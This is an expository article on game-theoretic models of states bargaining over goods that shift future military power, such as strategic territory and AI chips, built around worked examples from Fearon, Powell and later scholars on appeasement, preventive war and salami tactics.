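# Bargaining over technology that shapes future bargaining power

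## The bargaining problem and the terms needed to follow it

States often bargain under the threat of war, sometimes over things that would help them win one. High ground on a border, a port or a shipment of advanced computer chips is valuable in itself, and may also raise the holder's chance of winning a later conflict. Here, a "power-shifting good" means an object of this kind. A government may face a rival that would settle for such a good but may fight if refused it. Conceding the good may avert war, but the rival will then be stronger in later bargaining, and no higher authority can hold it to a promise to ask for nothing more.

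Finland faced this choice in 1939. According to the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. A looser parallel, involving technology, is the special licensing agreement for AI chips that Washington and Beijing negotiated. The agreement fell into doubt when the American chipmaker Nvidia stopped shipping the chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

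### Why war between informed states is a puzzle

War kills people, uses up money, and destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Both sides could therefore in principle do better by agreeing beforehand to roughly the split that the fighting would have produced. This holds even for a winner who thinks the war was worth fighting, because getting the same terms without a war would have been better still. Fearon argues that to explain a war between rational states, one has to identify what kept them from reaching such a deal.

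Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) presents a simple one-shot game in which two states divide a territory worth 1. State 2 offers state 1 a share, x. State 1 can accept the offer, reject it or go to war. If state 1 rejects it, state 2 can attack or leave things as they were. War is a lottery in which state 1 wins the whole territory with probability p (its military odds) and state 2 wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value, whoever wins.

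Suppose state 1 would win a war with probability p = 0.6, and fighting would destroy a share d = 0.2 of what is at stake. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to state 1, which will accept any share of at least that size rather than fight. War is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to state 2, so it will let state 1 have as much as 0.68. Any division that gives state 1 between 0.48 and 0.68 is better than war for both. In general, this bargaining range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d, so its width always equals d, the share that fighting would destroy. If p is 0.9 instead, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92.

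A state is dissatisfied if it would rather fight than live with the present division. State 1 is dissatisfied if it holds less than 0.48, and state 2 is dissatisfied if state 1 holds more than 0.68, so they cannot both be dissatisfied. Suppose state 1 holds 0.30. State 2 can offer it 0.48 and keep 0.52, which is more than the 0.32 it would get from war. It would make the same offer if state 1 held only 0.05, even though the concession would be far bigger. (If state 1 were the one making take-it-or-leave-it demands, it would demand and get 0.68.) In this game, appeasement, in the neutral sense of conceding to a dissatisfied state to avoid war, is always better than war for the state that concedes. Powell points this out because he finds it hard to reconcile with history, in which governments sometimes learn quite well whom they are dealing with and then decide to fight.

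The most familiar explanation for war is that the two sides disagree about the odds. Fearon imagines two parties splitting $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives the winner the whole sum. If both think the odds are even, the fight is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than that. If each is certain of winning, the fight is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can give both that much. He finds something like this in 1904, when Russian leaders felt almost sure of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

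But this kind of ignorance should fade as the fighting goes on, and many wars continue anyway. Powell notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the sides usually have a fair idea of each other's strength.

Another possible explanation for war is that the good cannot be divided. Powell replies that the two states could draw lots. If state 1 receives the whole territory with probability 0.6, the expected shares are 0.6 and 0.4, compared with 0.48 and 0.32 from war. But the loser of the draw may refuse to hand over the territory, so the underlying problem is keeping agreements rather than indivisibility.

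### Patience, costs and promises

The one-shot game ends when the two states strike a deal. Real states go on bargaining, so each has to weigh what it gets now against what it will get later. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to the next period relative to this one. With δ at 0.9, a benefit of 1 counts as 0.9 today if it arrives next period and 0.81 if it arrives the period after. A benefit of 1 in every period, starting now and continuing forever, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. With δ at 0.99, it is worth 100. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Applications* also describe δ as the probability that there will be a next round.

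In Fearon (1996), *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, a "period" includes the time a state needs to turn what it has just gained into military strength, so its length is not entirely arbitrary. The faster a receiver can do that, the shorter the period and the closer δ is to 1.

There are two ways to model the cost of war. Fearon subtracts a one-off loss, c, which makes war worth p/(1 − δ) − c to state 1. Powell mostly prefers to assume that fighting destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, which makes war worth p(1 − d)/(1 − δ). The choice matters when states are patient. Suppose the two states' one-off losses add up to 2. At δ = 0.9, the benefits to be divided are worth 10, so the losses equal a fifth of them, the same as d = 0.2. At δ = 0.99, the benefits are worth 100, so the losses equal only a fiftieth, while d = 0.2 still destroys a fifth. With a one-off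 loss, then, very patient states lose almost nothing from war relative to the benefits at stake, and Powell objects that even a trivial shift in power can then cause war in the model.

In repeated bargaining, a state is still dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to the present division, but now it compares fighting with living under that division forever. State 1 is dissatisfied if p(1 − d) > x when the cost of fighting is a fraction, or if p > x + c(1 − δ) when the cost is a one-off loss.

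A commitment problem exists when both sides prefer some deal to war but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it once it is stronger. This does not require bad faith or hidden ambitions. In the commitment arguments of Fearon's 1995 article, the states understand each other's motives perfectly, but no one can enforce the deal, and one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it.

### When the bargain changes the odds

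In many bargaining models, the military odds either stay fixed or change for outside reasons, such as one economy growing faster than the other. With a power-shifting good, they depend on the bargain, and p becomes a function, p(x), of the share that state 1 holds. Fearon's 1996 paper assumes that p(x) never falls as x rises and that a state holding everything is sure to win. The odds in any period depend on the previous period's division, because a state needs time to use what it has just taken. In the simplest version, p(x) = x, so 60 percent of the territory gives a 60 percent chance of victory. The curve can also be much steeper, or jump at a mountain pass or a river, and whether Fearon's states end up fighting depends on whether it jumps.

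In the earlier example, state 1 holds 0.30 and has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the value. Both states would prefer a permanent split at 0.55 to war, since state 1 would get 0.55 instead of 0.48 and state 2 would get 0.45 instead of 0.32. But suppose that moving from 0.30 to 0.55 raises state 1's chance of winning to 0.8. War is then worth 0.64 to state 1, so it is dissatisfied with the 0.55 it accepted one period ago. War is worth only 0.16 to state 2, and if state 1 sets the terms, it can push state 2 down to that level, half of what state 2 could have expected from fighting at the outset. A patient state 2 that foresees this may well refuse the 0.55 split, though it would have accepted the split if it were binding.

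Not every concession has this effect. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) distinguishes benefits, which states value for themselves, from capabilities, which matter only because they change who would win. Fearon's territory is both, as are chips that can run either a commercial service or a military one. A concession of pure benefits does not change p, so the reassuring result of the one-shot game still applies.

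### A challenger's demand and a leader's offer

Arguments about conceding power-shifting goods tend to run together two situations that call for different reasoning.

Sometimes a dissatisfied challenger demands the good, as Stalin did of Finland. The transfer itself shifts the odds, which would stay roughly the same if nobody conceded anything. The receiver's promise to stop making demands is the one in doubt.

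At other times power is about to shift whatever anyone concedes. A leader, meaning the state ahead in some technology, expects to pull further away from a laggard, the state behind. The laggard may then start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. In this case the leader is the one whose promises nobody can rely on, and it may give something away or hold itself back to shrink the coming gap. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will later have to accept, and need not fear an attack. His example is 1914, when German leaders watched Russian power grow. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but he thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He also briefly suggests that a rising state could transfer or limit the sources of its new strength instead of promising anything, an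 idea Chadefaux later modeled formally.

The same shipment can therefore create a shift in power if it goes to a challenger that would otherwise have stayed where it was, or reduce one if it goes to a laggard that was about to fall far behind. An official who cites the calming effect of a leader's offer to defend giving in to a demand is applying an argument about the second case to the first.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, describes an extreme version of the leader's position. Its author thinks that a country which alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way against all other states. Nobody could then hold that country to its earlier treaties. Rivals might therefore fight to stop it from getting there, even though they would much prefer a guaranteed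 share of the resulting wealth to a nuclear war. This is Fearon's reasoning applied to a much larger shift in power. The probability is the author's guess and isn't derived from a model.

The chip dispute between the United States and China fits neither situation neatly, partly because the retaliation is economic. Beijing has extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony while waiting to see how Washington enforces new chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The theory can still apply, because "war" in these models can stand for any costly fight whose outcome depends on what the parties already hold. Fearon's 1996 paper, for example, mentions firms that divide a market under the threat of a price war, which a larger market share would help a firm to win.

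### Where the problem came from, and what a judge of a concession must ask

Fearon credits Wagner (1994), in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, with first identifying the problem. Scholars had by then argued that an equal balance of power prevents war, that an unequal one does, and that the balance makes no difference. Wagner argued that each view follows from some plausible set of premises. He thought much depends on whether the terms of a compromise themselves shift power between the antagonists, and so change the chance that the agreement will hold. Fearon gave the problem about a page in 1995, under the heading of strategic territory and appeasement. The following year he produced what he believed was the first model of states bargaining repeatedly over a good that affects their future bargaining power. Historians had studied appeasement intensively since the 1930s, but Fearon thought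 nobody had analysed it as an instance of a general class of bargaining problems. Powell then tied the problem to preventive war and first-strike advantages, arguing that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all three.

Someone who has to decide whether to concede a power-shifting good needs answers to these questions, and a clear "no" to the first makes several of the others moot:

1. Does any deal that the two sides could actually keep beat war, once both allow for the shift in power?
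2. If one does, how large should the concessions be, and how quickly should they follow one another?
3. Is power about to shift anyway, and could a transfer or a self-imposed limit offset that?
4. Is the good territory, hardware or knowledge, and can the giver take it back or withhold the next instalment?
5. What does the receiver want, and would it stop once it had it?
6. What happened when states conceded territory, at Munich in 1938 and in Sinai in the 1970s, and when the United States shared civilian nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace programme?
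7. Can the giver share the benefits of the good and keep the leverage?
8. If the good is AI capability, could self-improvement turn a small concession into a decisive one?
9. Would offering frontier AI to a rival, or tolerating its leakage, make conflict less likely?

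## Testing whether any concession beats war

Conceding a power-shifting good makes no sense if the rival, once stronger, will leave the giver with less than it could have won by fighting at the outset. The giver therefore needs to know how much a stronger rival could credibly promise to leave it. Powell answers this with a general inequality that applies when two parties are dividing a stream of benefits, neither can commit to future divisions, either can fight to lock in a share, fighting wastes part of the total, and the balance of power shifts over time.

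### What a stronger rival can credibly promise

Let the rival be state 1 and the giver state 2. The benefits are worth 1 in each period, or B = 1/(1 − δ) in total. M1 and M2 are what the rival and the giver could each secure by going to war today. M1′ is what the rival could secure by waiting to fight until next period, after the concession has made it stronger.

The giver will keep the peace only if peace is worth at least M2 to it. In the current period, the rival can let the giver have everything, which is worth 1. From the next period on, the rival can get M1′ by fighting, so it cannot credibly promise to take less. The giver can then count on at most B − M1′, discounted by δ. The rival's best credible offer is therefore worth 1 + δ(B − M1′). If that is less than M2, the giver fights, even though it fully knows the rival's strength and aims.

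Since 1 + δB equals B, a little algebra turns this into a comparison of two quantities. War follows if

δM1′ − M1 > B − (M1 + M2).

The left side is the increase from one period to the next in what the rival can secure by fighting. The right side is the surplus that peace preserves, which is the total to be divided minus what the two parties could secure through war. When Powell's condition holds, peace is impossible, but war can still break out in some cases where the condition fails.

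### Gamblers, lumps and jumps

In Fearon's 1996 model, the rival makes demands and the giver either yields or fights. If each side's odds of winning a war change smoothly with the division of the disputed good, the two never fight, because the rival can always find a demand small enough to be worth granting (the next section covers the resulting gradual concessions). Fearon identifies three ways this can fail.

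The first is that leaders may like risk. A leader who would rather gamble on winning everything than take a safe share worth more than war's average payoff may choose war. Fearon finds this uninteresting, partly because few leaders seem willing to gamble with the survival of their regime. Powell's argument about drawing lots applies here too, since even a leader who likes risk would do better drawing lots with the same odds as war, without the destruction.

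A good may also be divisible only into fixed pieces. Fearon mentions a group of islands with worthless sea between them, and land that nationalists value only as a whole. In domestic politics, parties may have only a few electoral systems to choose from. Suppose the rival holds 0.30 and has a 0.40 chance of winning a war, each side would lose a one-off 0.5 by fighting, and the smallest possible concession would raise the rival's share to 0.31 and its chance of winning to 0.41. With δ at 0.9, war is worth 5.50 to the giver and conceding 5.55, so it concedes. With δ at 0.99, war is worth 59.5 and conceding only 58.6, so it fights rather than make the same concession.

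Patience has this effect because the benefit of conceding comes at once and the harm lasts. By conceding, the giver gets one more period of peace with 0.69 of the good and puts off the cost of war, but that gain is always small. Its military odds are then a percentage point lower in every later period, and this loss matters more the more the giver cares about the future. However finely the parties can divide the good, a patient enough giver will refuse to concede even the smallest share. War then follows at once if the rival is dissatisfied, and nothing changes hands if neither side is dissatisfied. With the kinds of odds curve that Fearon considers, this makes moderate imbalances of power dangerous, while rough equality and extreme inequality are peaceful.

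The remaining possibility is a jump, in which a small concession sharply changes the military odds even though the good itself is divisible. Fearon imagines two capitals on either side of a river. Each state can defend itself while it holds its own bank, but whichever gains a foothold on the far bank is sure to win. Since the rival can't commit to not exploiting a foothold, a state may prefer war to yielding any land at all. Leaders may also perceive a jump where none exists. Wagner suggested to Fearon that leaders do not think in smooth probabilities, and may believe that they have a chance with what they hold now but would be crushed if they gave up any more.

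### How large the jump has to be

Rivers and ridges are common, so it would matter a great deal if a jump of any size could start a war. Powell found that this result is fragile, because it depends partly on Fearon treating the cost of war as a one-off loss.

If war instead destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, the two sides' war values add up to (1 − d)B, so peace saves dB. Powell's inequality becomes (δp′ − p)(1 − d) > d, where p is the rival's odds before the concession and p′ its odds afterwards. For very patient states this simplifies to

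p′ − p > d/(1 − d).

If war would destroy a tenth of the benefits, a rise of more than 0.11 in the rival's probability of winning makes fighting certain. The threshold is 0.25 if war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and 0.67 if it would destroy two-fifths. If war would destroy half, the threshold is 1, and no rise could make war the better choice because a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

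If d = 0.2 and a rival holds 0.30 with odds of 0.40, war is worth 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 per period to the rival. That is more than it holds, so it is dissatisfied and the giver must concede or fight. War is worth 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the giver. If the smallest available concession would raise the rival's odds to 0.50, the rival would need 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 from then on to stay peaceful, and the giver would keep 0.60. That is more than 0.48, so a patient giver concedes. If the concession would instead raise the rival's odds to 0.75, the rival would need 0.60 and the giver would keep only 0.40, so the giver fights. The giver breaks even if the concession raises the rival's odds to 0.65, the original 0.40 plus the threshold of 0.25.

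This calculation assumes that the giver sets the terms in later rounds, offering the rival just enough to prevent war and keeping the whole surplus. Powell shows how much the result depends on that assumption. If the dissatisfied rival sets the terms, it will hold the giver down to its war value. A rise to 0.50 then leaves the giver with 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40, so it fights over a concession that it would have made if it set the terms. Even a rise to 0.41 leaves it with 0.472. A giver that gets none of the surplus has nothing to offset its loss of power, so any jump at all can bring war if the giver is patient enough. If the two sides split the surplus evenly, the threshold is 0.125 by the same arithmetic.

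Whether any concession beats war depends on who can make take-it-or-leave-it demands, so an analyst can't determine it from the military balance alone. A rival that can seize things and dare the giver to respond probably fits the second version of the model. Fearon had this kind of military grab in mind as one interpretation of his model.

In either version, the jump in the rival's odds at the river is large enough that the giver prefers war to any concession. Suppose each state holds half the land and the rival's odds of winning at the river are 0.65. War is then worth 0.52 to the rival, so it is dissatisfied with its half. Any land beyond the river would raise its odds to 1, a jump of 0.35. The giver could get 0.28 by fighting now, but after conceding land it could keep no more than 0.20, even if it set the terms.

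Powell derives the same threshold for two other dangers. When power is shifting for outside reasons, a patient declining state is sure to fight if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). When attacking first is an advantage, talks fail if a state's chance of winning is more than d/(1 − d) higher when it strikes first than when its rival does. A state that chooses to talk gives up the first strike, which has the same effect as a transfer of power. With d at 0.2, all three thresholds are 0.25. A concession can therefore be dangerous without changing who would win a long war, if it makes a surprise attack much more effective.

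### Costs that the basic test leaves out

The calculation so far leaves out the cost of deterring a stronger rival. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that it might have to consider starting a war at a moment of its own choosing. Powell models this expense as a separate cause of war, one that needs no shift in power. Two very patient states will not both accept the status quo if d, the share of resources that war destroys, is smaller than their combined military spending plus a term for the advantage of rearming first and attacking. Suppose they spend 0.15 of all resources on their militaries, and each state's chance of winning is 0.10 higher if it rearms and attacks than if its rival does. The total is 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.23, so at least one of them would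 rather attack even though war would destroy a fifth of everything. If conceding a good would force a state to spend more on arms permanently, the state should subtract that expense from what it expects to keep.

The basic test also treats each state as a single actor. In a small model by Powell, a ruling faction is more likely to stay in office if it fights and wins. Suppose its state would win a war with probability 0.6, war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the faction out of power always gets 20 percent of the state's resources, and victory would raise the rulers' chance of staying in office from 0.5 to 0.9. By Powell's formula, no division of the territory is acceptable to both the ruling faction and the other state, though many divisions would be better than war for each country as a whole. A giver that correctly judges the other country's interests could therefore still be wrong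 about what its government will accept.

### Shifts that are slow or uncertain

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war, in some cases only after a delay. His model lets power shift over any number of periods, whereas Powell's condition compares one period with the next and so might make a slow shift look safe.

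In one example, d stays at 0.2 and the rival's odds rise by 0.10 per period, from 0.40 to 0.90, whatever anyone does. Each step is far below the threshold of 0.25, but after five periods the rival can insist on 0.90 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the benefits forever. At δ = 0.95, even if the declining state took all the benefits until then, peace would be worth only about 0.44 per period to it on average, less than the 0.48 it would get from war at the outset. At δ = 0.9, the same peace is worth about 0.57, so large enough concessions can make peace better than war.

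This is consistent with Fearon's finding that peace holds when the odds of victory change smoothly. In his model the parties control the pace, and the rival can shrink its demands until each one is worth granting, whereas nobody can slow the rise in the calculation above. A concession whose effects keep growing after the handover resembles that calculation, so the giver should count the whole rise it expects, not just the first year's.

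Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, reach a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. In their model, the rising state has to pay to arm itself in every period, but could end that expense by fighting a war to settle the dispute. To prevent this, the declining state must compensate it for the expense. Each payment may be modest, but over a long enough transition the payments add up to more than the cost of a war.

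A giver that cares only about its average payoff can use much the same test under uncertainty. Suppose the rival again has odds of 0.40 and the giver sets the terms, but the giver can't tell whether a concession would raise those odds to 0.50 or to 0.75. Conceding would leave the giver with 0.60 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, compared with 0.48 from war. It should concede unless it puts the chance of the larger increase above 60 percent.

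In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) studied this kind of uncertainty for weapons technology. In each period of their model, chance determines whether a state acquires a new weapon. They found that when one side already has the weapon, war is more likely if the expected shift is large, probable and durable. They also found that the prospect of later wars makes an early one more likely. Earlier models did not show this effect because in them all future shifts favored the same side.

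Because states act on expectations, they can fight to prevent a shift in power that would never have come, or fail to act against one that does. Bas and Coe think this helps to explain why Truman did not use force to protect the American nuclear monopoly. The United States expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb than it did, and the first Soviet test came in 1949. Bas and Coe's model assumes that neither side controls the spread of the weapon, so it suits leakage and independent invention better than deliberate transfer.

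### The statistical record

Comparisons across countries offer only faint evidence that large shifts in power reliably cause wars. Frendem and his co-authors report that cross-national studies found that fast economic growth and high military spending explain little about when wars begin, even after controlling for regime type and other factors. They also point to several large shifts that passed peacefully, including Britain's retreat before the growing power of the United States in the nineteenth century and Japan's rapid growth in the 1980s.

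The theory is about what leaders expect, and growth and spending are poor measures of that. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) tried to improve on them by using a statistical model to forecast each state's future power. The higher a state's expected future chance of winning a war, the more likely another state was to start one against it. That finding supports the theory, but according to Frendem and colleagues, even this measure explains less than 1 percent of the variation in conflict.

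Even if the theory is right, the link between power shifts and war should look somewhat weak in the data. Wars are rare, so even a real cause will explain little of the variation between years with war and years without. The theory also predicts war only when a state is dissatisfied and the shift exceeds the surplus, and most shifts presumably don't meet both conditions. States may avert other wars by bargaining over power itself, which Chadefaux showed removes the problem wherever such bargaining is possible. In the model by Frendem and colleagues, a generous settlement backed by the threat of war is also possible under the conditions where earlier models predicted only war. If that model is right, an observer can't predict from the size of a shift which of the two will happen.

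These are reasonable defenses, but they also make the theory harder to refute. Single cases don't settle the matter either. *Putin's Preventive War* presents the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as consistent with the preventive logic, and lists China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 as earlier instances. Such cases suggest that the mechanism is real, but they don't show how often a shift of a given size leads to war. An official who expects a large shift in power should probably raise the estimated risk of war somewhat, from a low starting point. These studies follow shifts in power generally, not just concessions, so they are at best indirect evidence about what happens after a state hands over a power-shifting good.

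### What an analyst must estimate

An analyst needs the quantities in this table to apply the test. The figures come from the example with d = 0.2. They assume a patient giver that sets the terms, except in the row on later terms. Each row changes one quantity and holds the others fixed.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Where the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's present share | 0.30 | At 0.32 or more, the rival is not dissatisfied and the giver need not concede anything |
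| Rival's present odds | 0.40 | At 0.375 or less, the rival is not dissatisfied |
| Rival's odds after the concession | 0.50 or 0.75 | The giver should concede up to 0.65 and fight above it |
| Fraction destroyed by war | 0.20 | At 0.25 or more, the rival is not dissatisfied; below about 0.09, the giver fights even over a rise to 0.50 |
| Who sets later terms | The giver | The tolerable rise is 0.25 if the giver does, 0.125 if the sides split the surplus, and nothing if the rival does |
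| Giver's patience | δ near 1 | Below about 0.73, the giver makes even the concession that raises the rival's odds to 0.75, if a token transfer is enough |

An analyst who underestimates the cost of war may mistake a satisfied rival for a dissatisfied one and make an unnecessary concession. But the same error also makes war look like a better alternative to conceding than it is. A mistake about the rival's present odds affects the analyst's judgment of both whether the rival is dissatisfied and how big the jump would be. A rise to 0.70 is tolerable if those odds are really 0.50, but too large if they are 0.40.

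The effect of the good on the rival's odds is usually the hardest thing to know in advance. In this example, the giver loses more by overestimating that effect than by underestimating it. If it concedes because it expects the rival's odds to rise to 0.50, and they rise to 0.75, it ends up with 0.40 instead of the 0.48 it would have got by fighting. If it fights because it expects 0.75, when the odds would have risen only to 0.50, it gets 0.48 instead of the 0.60 it could have had in peace. The needless war therefore leaves the giver 0.12 worse off, compared with 0.08 for the mistaken concession, and it also harms the rival. This comparison does not apply if the rival sets the later terms, because the giver then loses by conceding in either case.

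## Choosing the size and pace of concessions

When no concession would cause a large jump in the military odds, a giver can usually find one it prefers to war. It then has to decide how much to hand over at once and how soon to hand over more. In Fearon's 1996 model, the giver makes small, repeated concessions of a good that shifts power, and whether the concessions ever stop depends on how strongly the good affects the odds.

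### How much a giver will yield at a time

State 1 is again the rival, which sets a new division in each period, and state 2 is the giver, which accepts it or fights. State 2 can judge a demand by comparing war now with war one period later. It can expect state 1 to push it to its limit again next period, which will leave it with exactly what war would give it then. If state 1 held x last period and now demands y, state 2 is indifferent when

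(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − y) + δ[(1 − p(y))/(1 − δ) − c].

The left side is the value of fighting now. The right side is the value of one more period of peace with what remains, plus the discounted value of fighting next period at worse odds.

Suppose p(x) = x, so that each state's chance of winning equals its share, with c = 1, δ = 0.9 and an even split at the start. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to state 2. If state 1 demands 0.51, state 2 keeps 0.49 this period and can fight next period with a 0.49 chance of winning. Fighting then would be worth 3.9, or 3.51 after discounting. Adding the 0.49 gives 4.00, the same as fighting now, so state 2 accepts. If state 1 demanded 0.52, accepting would be worth only 3.90 to state 2, so it would fight.

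If the odds change smoothly, state 1 can always find a demand that state 2 will accept. State 2 prefers accepting to war when it keeps the whole territory, and accepting becomes gradually less attractive as state 1 takes more. State 1 can therefore raise its demand until state 2 is indifferent between accepting and fighting, or until state 1 takes everything. (If the odds jump, there may be no such point of indifference.) State 1 also prefers that demand to war, because it gains everything that both sides save by not fighting. In the example, peace is worth about 6 to state 1, and war is worth only 4 if state 1's cost of fighting is also 1.

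With p(x) = x, every slice has the same size, c(1 − δ)², or 0.01. If the good had no effect on power, state 1 would demand c(1 − δ), or 0.10, in the first period and never ask for more. The effect on power thus makes state 2 resist much harder at first. But after ten periods state 1 has taken the same 0.10, and it keeps taking slices until state 2 disappears after about 50 periods.

State 2 has not made a mistake by its own standards, because its shrinking shares are worth about 4 in total, the same as war at the outset or 0.40 of the good forever. It accepts extinction largely because it values a benefit 50 periods away at about half a percent of the same benefit today. A more patient state concedes less each period. At δ = 0.99, each slice is 0.0001 and the process takes 5,000 periods. Part of that difference comes from treating the cost of war as a one-off loss. If war instead reduced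 state 2's payoff by 0.1 in every period, the slice at δ = 0.99 would be 0.001.

Real states do not always concede as peacefully as the model predicts. Fearon lists several that fought great powers even though they could expect to lose, including Denmark against Prussia, Finland against the Soviet Union and Chechnya against Russia. He suggests that they may have been protecting a reputation or hoping for outside help, or that their leaders had different incentives from their citizens. A rival that relies on the model and keeps demanding small concessions until nothing is left could therefore face a war it did not expect.

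### When the demands stop

The case p(x) = x sits on the border between two very different outcomes. To show this, Fearon lets the odds follow a straight line with slope b, so that

p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx,

with p kept between 0 and 1. If b is 0.5, gaining a tenth of the good raises state 1's odds by 5 percentage points. If b is 1.5, it raises them by 15. Fearon calls a slope below 1 "defense dominance", because a small state can still defend itself fairly well, and a slope above 1 "offense dominance". Other scholars use these terms for several different ideas, including the advantage of striking first.

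The division at which demands would stop is

x* = ½ + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b).

In each period, the distance between the current division and x* is multiplied by b/(1 − δ + δb). This factor is below 1 under defense dominance, so the division moves toward x*, and above 1 under offense dominance, so the division moves away from it.

With b = 0.5 and the same c and δ as before, x* is 0.70 and the factor is about 0.91. From an even split, state 1's share climbs toward 0.70, closing half the remaining gap roughly every seven periods. At 0.70, war would be worth 0.30 per period to state 2, the same as the share it holds, so it would fight over any further demand. Concessions make state 2 more willing to fight here because each 0.01 it gives up lowers its odds of winning by only half a percentage point, so its share shrinks faster than what it could expect to win in a war.

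If state 1 starts with 0.90 instead, it has to hand territory back. This case is the closest to that of a giver that can choose its own offers. State 2 holds 0.10 but could get 0.20 per period from war. If the good had no effect on power, state 1 would have to hand over 0.10 immediately. Here it can begin with 0.018, because state 2 expects its growing strength to bring more later. The concessions eventually add up to 0.20. A giver in this position can start with a much smaller concession than the rival's present strength seems to require, but should expect to concede more in total.

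With b = 1.5, x* is 0.30 and the factor is about 1.03. If state 1 starts with a share of 0.35, its share grows until state 2 disappears after about 70 periods. If it starts with 0.25, its share shrinks until only 0.10 is left. State 2 could then conquer the rest with certainty, but the gain would not be worth the cost of a war. Fearon compares this with Kecskemeti's observation, in a 1958 study of how wars end, that losers often keep some bargaining power even after their armies are destroyed.

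A slope slightly below 1 does not protect the giver. With these costs, x* reaches 1 when b is 0.8, so at any steeper slope a giver that starts from an even split loses everything to a rival with all the power to make demands. Lower war costs help the giver. If c were 0.025, x* would not reach 1 until b was 0.95, and at b = 0.5 the demands would stop at 0.55 instead of 0.70.

The table compares the paths from an even split, with c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

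| Slope of the odds (b) | First slice | State 1's share after 20 periods | Twentieth slice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.67 | 0.003 | Demands fade out near 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.70 | 0.010 | State 2 disappears after about 50 periods |
| 1.5 | 0.007 | 0.69 | 0.013 | State 2 disappears after about 30 periods |

The first demand is largest where the giver is safest, because the giver loses less of its strength by yielding. After 20 periods the three divisions look almost the same, though the concessions are nearly over in one case and state 2 has about ten periods left in another.

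### How much depends on who makes the offers

Fearon then drops the assumption that one side makes take-it-or-leave-it demands. He considers any procedure that lets both states fight in every period instead of accepting a division, and looks at peaceful paths that move in only one direction. A dissatisfied state will not stay on a path that moves against it, because it would do better to fight at once, before its odds of winning get worse.

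In the example with b = 0.5 and both sides' costs equal to 1, state 1 is dissatisfied when it holds less than 0.30, and state 2 is dissatisfied when state 1 holds more than 0.70, so the division ends up between 0.30 and 0.70 under any such procedure. State 1 gets 0.70 if it makes the demands and 0.30 if state 2 does. As the states become very patient, or the costs of war become very small, the range narrows to an even split.

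With b = 1.5, only the larger state can be dissatisfied, because its odds of winning grow faster than its share. State 1 becomes dissatisfied once it holds a share above 0.70, and every peaceful path from there leads to state 2 being eliminated or nearly eliminated. Between 0.30 and 0.70 neither state is dissatisfied, and the bargaining procedure determines what happens. Fearon conjectures that a division in this range would last if both states had to agree to any change.

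When p(x) = x, neither state is ever dissatisfied, so the slow elimination comes entirely from state 1's ability to impose new divisions and dare state 2 to respond. If a transfer requires the giver's consent, the giver can avoid this process by refusing the first concession.

Fearon also tentatively predicts from these results that periods of offense dominance should leave fewer, larger states. This fits some accounts of how Europe consolidated, but the model has only two states, and he admits to taking some liberty with the model.

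Hirshleifer, Boldrin and Levine (2009), in *The Slippery Slope of Concession*, show that the likely loser can always avoid wasteful conflict through a series of small concessions if the two sides have common knowledge and are equally patient. They treat the failure of either condition as a possible explanation for conflict. Fearon's example shows how a lack of common knowledge can lead to war. If war would cost state 2 only 0.8 but state 1 believed the cost was 1, state 1 would demand 0.01, more than the 0.008 state 2 would tolerate, and war would follow.

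*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) studies repeated bargaining in which past agreements shape the status quo and players can commit to a demand at a small cost. In the equilibria Pei considers, players never commit to demanding less than the whole surplus if the status quo evolves independently of their agreements. When agreements shape the status quo, very patient players can settle on half each in almost every period. Pei shows that such equilibria exist, but does not show that real bargainers would find them.

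### Slicing up one victim or several

Repeated small gains of this kind are known as salami tactics, a phrase that the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi used for removing his opponents slice by slice. *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines them as repeated, limited faits accomplis by expanding powers that want to avoid a major war. It finds that they are most attractive when retaliation would be costly, reversal is unlikely, seizure is easy, the expanding power can calm fears of further predation, and more remains to be taken. Costly retaliation also makes them more attractive in Fearon's model, where a higher c means larger slices. Calming fears plays no part in that model, because state 2 knows exactly what further demands will follow and yields anyway.

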